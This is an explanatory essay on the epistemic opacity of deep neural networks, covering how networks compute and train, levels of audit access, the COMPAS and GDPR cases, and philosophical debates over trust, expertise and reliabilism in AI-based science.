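# Epistemic opacity in deep neural networks: what laypeople, experts and anyone at all can know about them

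## What can be read off a neural network and what cannot

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers write the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in it from examples, and a large network has billions or trillions of them. Chatbots, image recognition and machine translation use such networks, which people often call black boxes. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its results.

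People who call a neural network a "black box" may have different complaints. A bank customer may mean that the bank will not show its system to outsiders. An engineer who has the whole system on her own machine may mean that she cannot say why it gave a certain answer. Some writers make the stronger claim that no human being could take in a full account of the system, and others mean that nobody can predict what it will do. Resolving one complaint does not necessarily resolve the others. For example, publishing the system would satisfy the customer but would not help the engineer. How deep the opacity goes, and whether research can reduce it, depends on which complaint is at issue, and sorting them out starts with what a network contains.

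### How a network computes

A neural network is built from neurons, named by loose analogy with brain cells. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, the activation function. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define a network as the repeated composition of such neurons. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, until the last layer gives the answer. Counts of a network's weights usually include the biases, and news reports call both "parameters". The numbers that neurons pass along, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

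One common activation function leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With it, a network can be small enough to work by hand. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two neurons in a middle layer:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

A small network takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, computes $h_1 = \max(0, a - b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, b - a)$, and outputs $h_1 + h_2$. Its six weights are 1 and −1 into $h_1$, −1 and 1 into $h_2$, and 1 and 1 into the output, and its biases are all zero. For the input (3, 5), $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 2, so the output is 2. For (5, 3), the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ swap and the output is again 2. For (7, 7), it is 0. A few tries are enough to see that the network computes the distance between the two numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, relies on the same identity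 for a single number $x$, whose absolute value is $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$.

Knowing that the network computes "the distance between two numbers" is different from knowing its six weights. Someone who knows this description can see that the order of the inputs does not matter and that adding 10 to both changes nothing. They can also give the answer for 1,000,000 and 999,998 without any multiplication. No single weight contains this information. Changing the last weight from 1 to −1 makes the output $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $x_1 - x_2$ for every input, so the network does plain subtraction and (3, 5) gives −2. With the original weights but no activation function, the two middle neurons cancel and the output is always 0.

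All the weights can also change without affecting the network's results. For example, doubling the four weights in the middle layer and halving the two at the output changes all six numbers, but every input still gives the same result. We therefore can't tell whether two networks do the same thing from how similar their lists of weights look, since a difference in one weight can be enough to change the results.

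### How training sets the weights

Nobody has to know in advance that 1 and −1 are the right weights for the job. In supervised learning, the simplest kind, researchers collect examples of inputs with their correct outputs (here, pairs of numbers with their distances) and start the network off with random weights. They also choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's output lies from the correct one. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. All the slopes together are the gradient. Each weight then moves a short way against its own slope. Stein and Raidl give the rule for one step, which in slightly simpler notation is

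$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is one weight, $n$ counts the steps, $L$ is the loss at the current weights, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, a small number that the researchers pick.

Suppose the toy network has one wrong weight, the one from $h_2$ to the output, which is 0.5 instead of 1. For the input (3, 5), the network then outputs 1 instead of 2, so the squared error is 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to this weight is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the squared error drops to 0.04. A second step raises the weight to 0.98.

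That calculation is a simplification, because it holds the other five weights fixed. Real training changes all the weights at once, even though each slope is accurate only if the others don't change. At the same learning rate, the first step would also change the two weights leading into $h_2$ from −1 and 1 to −0.7 and 1.5, and the output would overshoot 2 and reach 4.86. With a learning rate of 0.01, the joint step avoids this and lowers the loss from 1 to about 0.54. Stein and Raidl describe this as feedback. The gradient that moves each weight depends on the current values of all the weights, and every move alters the gradient for the next step. This is a minor complication with six weights, but with billions it is one reason why training is hard to follow even for people who can watch every step.

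Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, conclude that the training procedure is transparent and that only the trained network is opaque. They point out that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write their own version of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating the gradient. Stein and Raidl would dispute that training is transparent. They argue that researchers who have the algorithm, the settings, the data and the code have a complete representation of the training process, but can still rarely predict how well a given way of drawing the random starting weights will work. They cite a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues in which the same network learned its task from one set of starting weights and failed to converge from another, though the bell curves used to draw the two sets differed in only one parameter. The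 disagreement is partly about words, since Duede and Davey mean that anyone can know the rule, while Stein and Raidl mean that knowing the rule is not enough to predict the result.

After training, researchers test the network on examples they kept out of the training data. A good score is evidence that the network will do well on more examples of the same kind, but not evidence of how it gets them right.

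### Seventy billion weights

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, rest on the same principles. They take in text as numbers and output a score for every candidate for the next word or word fragment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models, lists 80 layers for the version with 70 billion weights, with each word fragment represented by 8,192 numbers as it passes through them. One part of each layer expands these to 28,672 numbers. A single table of weights connecting the two sets of numbers has 8,192 × 28,672 entries, or about 235 million. Someone reading one weight a second, day and night, would need about seven and a half years for that table and about 2,200 years for the whole model. That model is not large by current standards. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot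 unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), and reading them at the same rate would take about 89,000 years.

Someone who read and remembered all 70 billion weights would know which number multiplies which at every connection in the model. Working out the next word of a sentence would take them roughly one multiplication per weight, or another 2,200 years at one per second. They would then know which word the model gives, but they would still lack a description, like "the distance between two numbers", of what the model does with sentences of that sort and why it ranked this word highest.

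Trained networks are hard to read partly because of their size and partly because their neurons have no labels. In the toy network the middle neurons are easy to name. For example, $h_1$ is the amount by which the first number exceeds the second. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, contrasts neural networks with ordinary linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Each variable in a regression stands for something measured, such as age or income, and anyone can read off from the formula how the result depends on it. The middle neurons of a trained network come without names, and somebody has to find out what each of them responds to, if it is any one thing. Duede also notes that neural networks are universal approximators, which means that with enough neurons the same general form can come close to almost any function. Knowing a network's general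 form therefore tells us little about which function it computes, because that depends on a mass of unlabelled numbers.

Having access to a network is different from understanding it. Duede writes that deep networks are "fully transparent" in a purely mathematical sense, because all the weights can be inspected and a computer can carry out every operation on them. Yet their logic remains "largely semantically unintelligible". For example, Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot had put the model's full weights online for anyone to download and modify. No fuller access to the weights is possible, but a person who downloads them has not learned how the model answers a question.

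A long calculation need not be opaque, however. Duede and Davey illustrate this with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a program that checked 1,834 cases over more than a month of computing. No human can go through that run step by step, but Appel and Haken had written the method themselves and could in principle have said at any moment which case the program was on and what it was doing with it. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to tell which cases are four-colourable, has never made a mistake in tests, and gets through all 1,834 in about a minute. An observer might be able to say which case the network is working on, but not what method it uses to reach its answer.

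The example shows only that having a trained network's weights does not mean knowing its method, whereas a program's author knows the program's method from the start. It does not support Duede and Davey's broader conclusion that in general it is not possible to determine the rules by which a trained network turns inputs into outputs. Someone might still work out the method afterwards with enough effort and the right tools, as is obviously possible for the toy network.

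### Black, gray and white boxes

The term "black box" spread among engineers during the Second World War, when the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed components such as amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. An engineer could use one by knowing what went in and what came out. The basic meaning is the same today, in that an observer can examine only a black box's inputs and outputs. An observer can examine everything inside a white box and some of what is inside a gray box.

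*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to AI systems, with colour names borrowed from software testing and computer security. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system inputs of their own design and analyse the outputs. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the activations of some neurons or the probabilities from which the system draws its next word. It varies in degree, and the most permissive form, which the paper calls de facto white-box access, lets the auditor run any analysis on the system indirectly but not copy its weights. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor train the network further. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developers built the system and how they use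 it: the training data, source code, documentation and results of internal tests.

The levels matter because some questions cannot be answered from inputs and outputs alone. The toy network and its twin with doubled and halved weights give the same output for every input, so no series of queries could tell them apart. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical circuit can produce the same outward behaviour. Queries are also limited in practice. Casper and colleagues observe that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor has to guess which to try and can miss a rare failure.

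"Gray box" has three largely unrelated meanings. In engineering, it is a model whose structure comes from theory and whose remaining numbers come from data. For example, a physicist builds a gray-box model by assuming that a cup of coffee cools in proportion to its difference from room temperature, then measuring one cup to find the rate. To a software tester or an auditor, a gray box is a system that they are allowed to inspect only in part. More loosely, the term means a system that people partly understand.

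Kimi K3's colour depends on the usage. It is a white box by access, because its weights are public. It is close to a black box by the engineer's standard, because almost nothing in its equations comes from a theory of language or of the world, and training supplied the rest. It is a gray box by understanding, and how dark a gray is a question for research. Below, the colours refer to access unless the text says they refer to understanding.

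### Opaque to whom

The standard definitions of opacity come from work on computer simulations, such as those of the weather or of molecules. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque "relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know them all. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, and Duede and others have since applied his terms to neural networks.

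Both definitions mention a knower, so a network can be opaque only to someone in particular. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system. When a bank's software rejects a credit card application, the bank may be able to find out why, while the applicant cannot. The same system is then opaque to the applicant but not necessarily to the bank. Ordinary opacity also depends on time. The toy network is opaque to someone who has just seen its six weights, but not a few minutes later. Essential opacity does not depend on time, because nothing that X learns will remove it. It is still relative to the knower, though, because a being of another nature, with a better memory or a much longer life, might know what X cannot.

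The definitions require X to know *all* the relevant elements, so a network of which experts understood nine tenths would still count as opaque to them. (Humphreys remarks that anyone who wants a definition of partial opacity can easily construct one.) They do not specify which elements are relevant. Humphreys says only that this depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs to see a certain step and another finds it too trivial to mention. If every weight in a neural network is a relevant element, then a network with 70 billion weights is essentially opaque to any human being, because nobody could read that many in a lifetime. If what matters is some shorter description of the method that the weights carry out, then the network's opacity depends on whether such a description exists and whether people can find and follow it.

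The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes advanced AI as unexplainable, incomprehensible and unpredictable, all of which go beyond opacity in Humphreys' ordinary sense. A system is unexplainable if no accurate account of it is simpler than the system itself. It is incomprehensible if an accurate account exists but no human can understand it. It is unpredictable if an observer cannot say in advance, at a stated level of detail, what it will do.

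## The view that opacity depends on who is looking

Humphreys' definition makes opacity relative to a knower, so part of the black box problem may come from people's limitations rather than from the network. The best-known attempt to separate the causes is the sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), which traces the opacity of algorithms to three sources: companies and governments keep some algorithms secret, most people lack the training to read them, and some are so large and complex that even that training does not help.

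### Secrecy, skill and scale

There are ordinary reasons to keep a system secret. A lender that publishes its scoring formula gives it to competitors, and a company that publishes its spam filter helps spammers evade it. Disclosing the system to the public, or at least to an inspector, removes this obstacle. A lack of technical skill is a different obstacle, because code on a public website may still mean nothing to most of the people it affects. They can take a course or find somebody to explain it. Neither obstacle affects an engineer who has the system on her own machine and knows how to read it.

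Scale and complexity stop her too. Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the way human beings reason. Kimi K3, with its public weights, is an example of what remains once secrecy and lack of skill are out of the way. (Why size should defeat trained people is a separate matter.)

For the purposes of Burrell's scheme, an expert needs both the training to read a system and access to it, and a person can have one without the other. A professor of machine learning who can't get access to a bank's model is not much better off than the bank's customers, because she knows which questions to ask about the model but can't answer them.

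One of these obstacles can also conceal another. When a bank refuses to explain a decision, the applicant cannot tell whether it is withholding its reasons or does not know them.

### A score that is secret but probably simple

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica reported that its scores showed apparent racial bias, and COMPAS has since become a standard example of a machine that nobody understands. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, mentions it when describing programs whose engineers know what data went in but often not how the data affected the result. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, classify it differently. They follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who pointed out in 2019 that COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, while its documentation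 suggests that it is not especially complex.

Rudin seems to be right about this. The maker's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a sum of five items, each multiplied by a weight. The items are the defendant's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of breaking the rules of supervision. The guide does not give the weights. Anyone who had them could work out a score on paper and see how much each item counted. Rudin also published a much shorter rule that predicts rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS does. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

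The secrecy has still had consequences. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS score. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company would not reveal how it was calculated. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016 but told judges to treat such scores with caution.

COMPAS is closed to almost everyone but probably easy to follow, so a court could end most of its opacity by ordering the company to publish five numbers. No court order would make Kimi K3 any clearer, because it is already open to everyone. Ross notes that a program without access to a person's race can reach much the same judgment from a combination such as postcode and university. Her worry about hidden discrimination applies to both systems, but an auditor can look for such a combination directly in a five-item formula, whereas in a deep network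 the auditor first has to find out which combinations it uses.

### What an applicant can demand to be told

European law gives people in Loomis's position somewhat more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, and if so, of what. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor, and she wanted to know how the company had reached that result.

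The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The judges suggested that the company might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

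In Burrell's terms, the ruling addresses both secrecy and lack of skill. Publishing the multipliers would end the secrecy, but many applicants could not use them, so the company also has to explain what they mean. Sending the confidential parts to an authority reflects a more general argument in *Algorithmic opacity as a principal agent problem*, that a company has far fewer good reasons for secrecy once it can disclose different things to different audiences.

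A network's scale poses a different problem. Suppose a network refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €2,000 a month. The bank can rerun it with €2,100, then €2,200, and find that it would have approved the loan at €2,300. This works as well for a network with billions of weights as for a five-item formula, and nobody has to understand either. The applicant learns something true and useful, but not whether €2,300 would have been enough if she had also been ten years younger. The bank doesn't learn that either unless it runs that case too. If the court's "procedure and principles" means more than a few such reruns, a bank with a deep network may be unable to comply, however willing it is. The judgment leaves open what should happen then.

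### Different people need different facts

The court's refusal to accept a formula as an explanation fits well with an earlier argument by the philosopher Zednik in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). Zednik starts from Humphreys' "epistemically relevant elements", the things a person must know for a process not to be opaque to them, and argues that which elements are relevant depends on what the person has to do. An element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain something about the system that matters for their role.

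Zednik illustrates this with a program that assesses the risk of a loan. A bank teller enters the applicant's details and needs to know, for instance, that the date of birth starts with the year. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant needs to know which of her circumstances counted against her, and earlier customers, whose records trained the program, may want to know what information about them it contains. A regulator has to find out whether a foreign place of birth raises the program's estimate of risk. The engineer, who may have to fix that, needs to know which variables inside the program carry the information from input to output. The program can therefore be transparent to the teller but opaque to the engineer, and the engineer's knowledge would not help the teller.

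Zednik sorts these needs using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between several questions one can ask about any information-processing system. Tellers mostly ask *what* the program does, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. Engineers also ask *how* it does this. Applicants and regulators ask *why*, and Zednik takes this to be a question about the world outside the program. They want to know which facts about people the program responds to and whether those are the right ones. Answering this may require examining the program's environment rather than its internal workings.

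An old and probably apocryphal story shows the difference. A network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs and did very well. Then somebody noticed that all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, so the network was classifying the weather. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that, but doesn't need to know the network's weights. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer, can reveal the problem by highlighting the sky.

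This seems right as an account of what people need, and it explains why publishing all the weights satisfies so few of them. It is less helpful about where the facts come from. Laypeople rely on experts to explain the network, so it matters whether the experts understand it themselves. When the bank tells an applicant that her low income counted against her, somebody must have established that it did. If the engineer cannot establish it, the applicant may get a plausible but false explanation and have no way of noticing. Zednik sees part of the difficulty and observes that networks often pick up on subtle patterns for which people have no name, in which case a heatmap may show nothing that anyone recognises.

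### Deferring to experts

Ross points out that people routinely stake their lives on other people's understanding, for example when they leave home because a meteorologist has forecast a hurricane, or buy an alarm because somebody has told them that carbon monoxide kills. Most could not check the reasoning behind either piece of advice. A doctor can partly explain a diagnosis, but the patient would need something like a medical school education for it to be fully transparent. The expert's reasoning is itself a black box to laypeople, in the sense that they don't fully understand it, and Ross holds that deferring to it is both reasonable and ethical.

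She uses this to reframe a debate about double standards. Some philosophers think we demand more transparency from AI than from people, and others reply that we should. Both camps compare AI with an ordinary person making an ordinary decision, who should be able to give reasons that most people can follow. Ross thinks the specialist is a better comparison, since nobody expects a specialist's reasons to make sense to everyone. On her view, people demand transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust. If there is another sign that it does, we may be entitled to use the system even if it stays opaque, and in medicine or agriculture refusing to use it could also do harm.

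A simulation study gives Ross's side some support. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search for a path through a network of ideas, from what the listener already knows to what the explainer wants to convey. The search can fail even if the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and wants to help, and it may be harder for a more knowledgeable explainer. If this model is fair, some deference to experts would remain even if they understood every AI system completely.

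Still, deferring to a meteorologist works partly because other meteorologists can follow her reasoning and will say so if it is bad, so the layperson does not need to understand it. Ross herself writes that for very complex models there may be no one, builder or user, who knows how much each piece of data contributed to a prediction. If no one does, nobody can check the model's predictions the way other meteorologists check hers, and the comparison with a specialist gives less reason to defer to the model.

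### When there may be no expert

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, builds an argument on this gap. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which many philosophers of science share. On this view, scientists work in teams in which no member could vouch for the whole result, and members often lack the training to check each other's work, so they manage by trusting one another. Trust in this sense is more than reliance. I can rely on a rope, but it can't betray me as a trusted colleague can. Trust makes sense only towards someone who can answer for what they do. Peer review, training and written records of method all exist to keep this trust from being blind.

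Instruments used to fit this picture easily. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope relies on it because she trusts its designers, who do understand it. Koskinen claims that deep networks break this chain of trust. If a network is essentially opaque, so that no human could know everything relevant about how it works, then its developers don't fully understand it either, and a biologist who trusts them is not relying on anyone who does.

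The case Koskinen describes differs from ordinary teamwork because it involves a part that nobody understands. No single person understands every part of an airliner, but each part has somebody who understands it.

She gives two reasons why this matters in practice. First, scientific work involves value judgments. A program that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased has to balance the risk of missing a disease against the risk of a false alarm in every borderline case. A human colleague can explain how she struck that balance, but a network may have acquired its balance in training without anyone choosing it. Second, networks make strange mistakes. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small colourful sticker that made image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in the picture. A scientist will notice if the classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but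 she might miss a less obvious error, because she doesn't understand the network well enough to know where to look.

Koskinen objects to using an opaque network's output as evidence. If a network only suggests a hypothesis, which scientists then test by other means, its opacity does no harm, because the justification for the hypothesis does not depend on the network.

The weak point is the word "essentially", because whether it applies again depends on what counts as a relevant element. If every number in the computation counts, then nobody understands a long weather simulation either, yet meteorologists take responsibility for such simulations every day. If a description of the method is enough for understanding, then "there is nobody who understands it" describes only the present state of research and could become false for one network after another.

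### Peters on responsibility and human opacity

Uwe Peters replied to Koskinen twice. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, first notes that much of AI-based science uses simple models that scientists understand well. As Rudin has argued, such models often do about as well as deep networks when the data are meaningful, well-organised quantities. This applies to cases like COMPAS but to far less of the work on photographs or protein sequences, and Peters allows that some opaque models may have no transparent substitute.

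The main argument is about responsibility. Koskinen assumes that people can take full responsibility for a tool only if they fully understand how it works inside. Peters thinks it is enough that they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and gives reliable results. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, even though a child's brain is more complicated than any network and they often have no idea why the child did it. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard would let developers disown their products by saying that nobody understands them.

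The child is not a very good example. The parents' liability means that the neighbour gets paid for the broken window, but it gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. When a network's output is used as evidence, the question is whether to believe it. Koskinen made a similar point in her answer. She accepted that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for their systems, and denied only that they can take *informed epistemic* responsibility. In the second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters responds that developers shape what a network learns through their choice of data, tests and corrections, and so have epistemic responsibility as well.

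Peters' stronger point is that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan might explain her diagnosis by citing the plaques in a certain region, her training on thousands of scans and her excellent record. She can't be certain that the plaques led her to the diagnosis, since people have limited insight into their own thinking. Peters argues that if scientists accept her reasons anyway, they should be ready to accept similar ones for a network: a map of the features that mattered, an account of its training, and its record. If Koskinen's standard rules out the network, it also rules out the radiologist, and scientists could not trust one another.

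Koskinen had anticipated part of this. She holds that the justification of a scientific claim must be public, so that others can examine it, but need not retrace the thoughts that led to the claim. The radiologist's colleagues can look at the plaques and decide whether they support the diagnosis, whatever her reasoning was. They can do the same if a network highlights plaques. But if it highlights a faint texture that no one has ever connected with the disease, they can examine only the network's track record.

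Peters also lists what developers must do to earn trust. Their models must be accurate, and experts must have verified and validated them. Developers must work with scientists on the design, and keep monitoring and constraining the model. The explanations that accompany its outputs must be understandable, plausible, consistent, and "sufficiently faithful" to what it does. Developers can test faithfulness by, for example, covering the highlighted part of an image to see whether the network's performance drops, or comparing several explanation methods to see whether they agree. Peters admits that none of these tests is foolproof and leaves it to scientists and developers to settle how faithful an explanation must be. So the reply depends on sufficiently faithful explanations of large networks being possible, which it does not establish.

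It also leaves out a difference between the two kinds of opacity. Psychologists have long studied human error, and scientific procedure contains many precautions against it, such as not telling researchers which patients received the drug. The toaster sticker suggests that networks fail in ways those precautions don't guard against. New precautions can be developed, but somebody has to discover each failure first.

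*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes a related proposal that does not rely on the models' inner workings. It holds that reasons serve a social function in science, because they let researchers evaluate claims, find points of disagreement and build on one another's work. A team of models with different designs and training could serve that function by making its disagreements visible. When the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret because models trained on much the same data may share the same mistake.

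### Trusting the record

The other line of reply, which began with computer simulations, is to give up on insight and consider only whether the system works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) restate Humphreys' definition in terms of justification, so that a process is opaque to people who do not have access to all the steps that justify its result and cannot survey them (check them in a finite time). These conditions are distinct, since a computer might discard steps too quickly for anyone to see, or save every step and leave a record too long to check. Somebody who knows the hardware can justify each step of a program that prints two words on a screen, but nobody can do that for a large simulation.

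Durán and Formanek conclude that scientists can be justified in believing a computer's results without surveying every step of the computation. Otherwise, scientists would have no right to believe most computer results. Their position, computational reliabilism, is a version of an older theory in epistemology, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can see how the process works. Scientists can establish reliability from outside, using four sources. The first is verification and validation, which check whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold up under changed assumptions. The other two are the history of successful and failed uses, and the knowledge of experts. Durán (2025) has since extended the approach to machine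 learning, and contrasts it with transparency, the approach of looking for justification inside the algorithm.

The sources do not all apply equally well to neural networks. A weather simulation starts from equations that physicists have reasons to believe, so engineers can verify the program against them, and experts can say where the equations are likely to fail. A trained network has no such equations. Engineers can verify that the computer multiplies correctly, but they have no independent statement of the method the weights should carry out. Judging the network's reliability therefore depends mostly on comparing its outputs with the world, that is, on its track record.

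In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that a network's track record alone cannot justify relying on it. Suppose a network gets 10,000 randomly chosen test cases right. One can then conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it errs on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases of that kind. The result does not support any conclusion about other kinds of case, and there may be many of these outside the test. Duede points to evidence that networks with equally good test results can behave very differently in use, and to fields in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Scientists could judge where a transparent model will break down by looking at how it works, but with an opaque one they have to wait and see. Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on grounds that philosophy has yet to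 describe, since the usual reasons for trusting instruments or experts do not apply.

AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example for the reliabilists. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure. Determining that structure in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold2 predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that nobody needs to understand the network, provided that researchers have convincingly established its reliability for the purpose at hand and are themselves trustworthy.

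The tests were good. The organisers of a regular competition give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined but not yet published, so no entrant can have seen the answers. On Ortmann's account, the biologist still has to trust other people, but she now trusts those who tested the instrument instead of those who understood it. The testers can answer for their tests, which gives Koskinen at least some of the accountability she asks for.

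How far the tests reach remains an open question. Laboratories have determined roughly 300,000 protein structures, and AI has predicted more than 200 million, so fewer than one in 600 has an experimental counterpart. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that scientists largely take the untested predictions at face value and use them for further modelling, for example in the search for new drugs, with experiments coming much later. AlphaFold2 gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and users can see from it where to be careful, but the score also needs a track record. Koskinen's point about values also remains open. Ortmann can avoid it with AlphaFold2 because a protein has a shape whatever anyone thinks about it, so there is a right answer to test against. Whether a borderline scan should count as diseased depends partly on how bad each kind of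 error would be, which a competition cannot settle.

Medicine raises a further difficulty because a doctor treats one patient at a time. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who follows a reliable but opaque system may not *know* that its output is correct, even when it is. They assume that a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. The doctor has evidence that the system is usually right, but cannot tell whether this patient is one of the exceptions. Someone who rejects the assumption about knowledge can reject the conclusion, but the doctor still has the practical problem of identifying the exceptions. A doctor usually understands the chemistry of a blood test no better, but somebody at the laboratory can tell him which medicines distort the result, whereas there may be nobody who can give similar warnings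 about an opaque system.

Doboszewski and Elder arrive at a more limited form of reliabilism from their study of black hole imaging. The Event Horizon Telescope combines observations from radio dishes around the world, and its analysts cannot keep up with the data. The black hole image released in 2019, for example, came from observations made in 2017. Neural networks could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make these networks explainable, but would allow them only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. They worry more about the physics simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, on which some of the proposed networks would be trained. Scientists do not fully understand these simulations either, and a network can reliably reproduce a simulation that is wrong.

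Their condition is sensible, but it is easiest to meet where a network is least needed. If a slower method exists, scientists can check a sample of the network's results against it and have some confidence in the rest. But when no other method can do what the network does, they have nothing to compare its results with until they can test its predictions against observations.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, grant Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but answer that science also aims at understanding, which even a perfect record would not provide. They accept relying on a human expert because the expert understands the result and others can question them. When no human understands a result, the community as a whole lacks that understanding. Heidari and Mohseni would still use results that work, just as doctors used general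 anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism and still prescribe lithium without one. They would record an AI system's discoveries as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to research that tries to explain them.

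## The view that opacity comes from size and can be reduced

Critics have blamed the opacity of deep networks on each of several features that distinguish them from simple statistical models. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines five of these features separately and concludes that a network's size prevents experts from saying why it gives its answers. If he is right, networks are opaque in the same way as many other large models, and the remedy is to find smaller models that do nearly the same thing.

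### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard considers five possible sources of opacity, starting with size. Two others are continuity (networks calculate with continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no values) and nonlinearity (doubling an input need not double its effect). The last two are what he calls instrumentality (the middle neurons have no fixed meaning) and incrementality (training adjusts the weights step by step, on small batches of examples in a random order).

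For each property, he asks whether it causes inference-opacity, which means that experts who inspect the network cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He also asks whether it causes training-opacity, which means that they cannot say how the network's weights came from its training data. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

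To find what causes opacity, Søgaard takes a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adds one property and asks whether the model has become opaque. If it has, that property is enough by itself to cause opacity, though other properties may be enough too. He doesn't try the reverse, removing a property from an opaque network to see whether it becomes clear, because that test fails if there are several causes. Shortening the sentences in a book, for example, will not make it easy to read if its subject is also hard.

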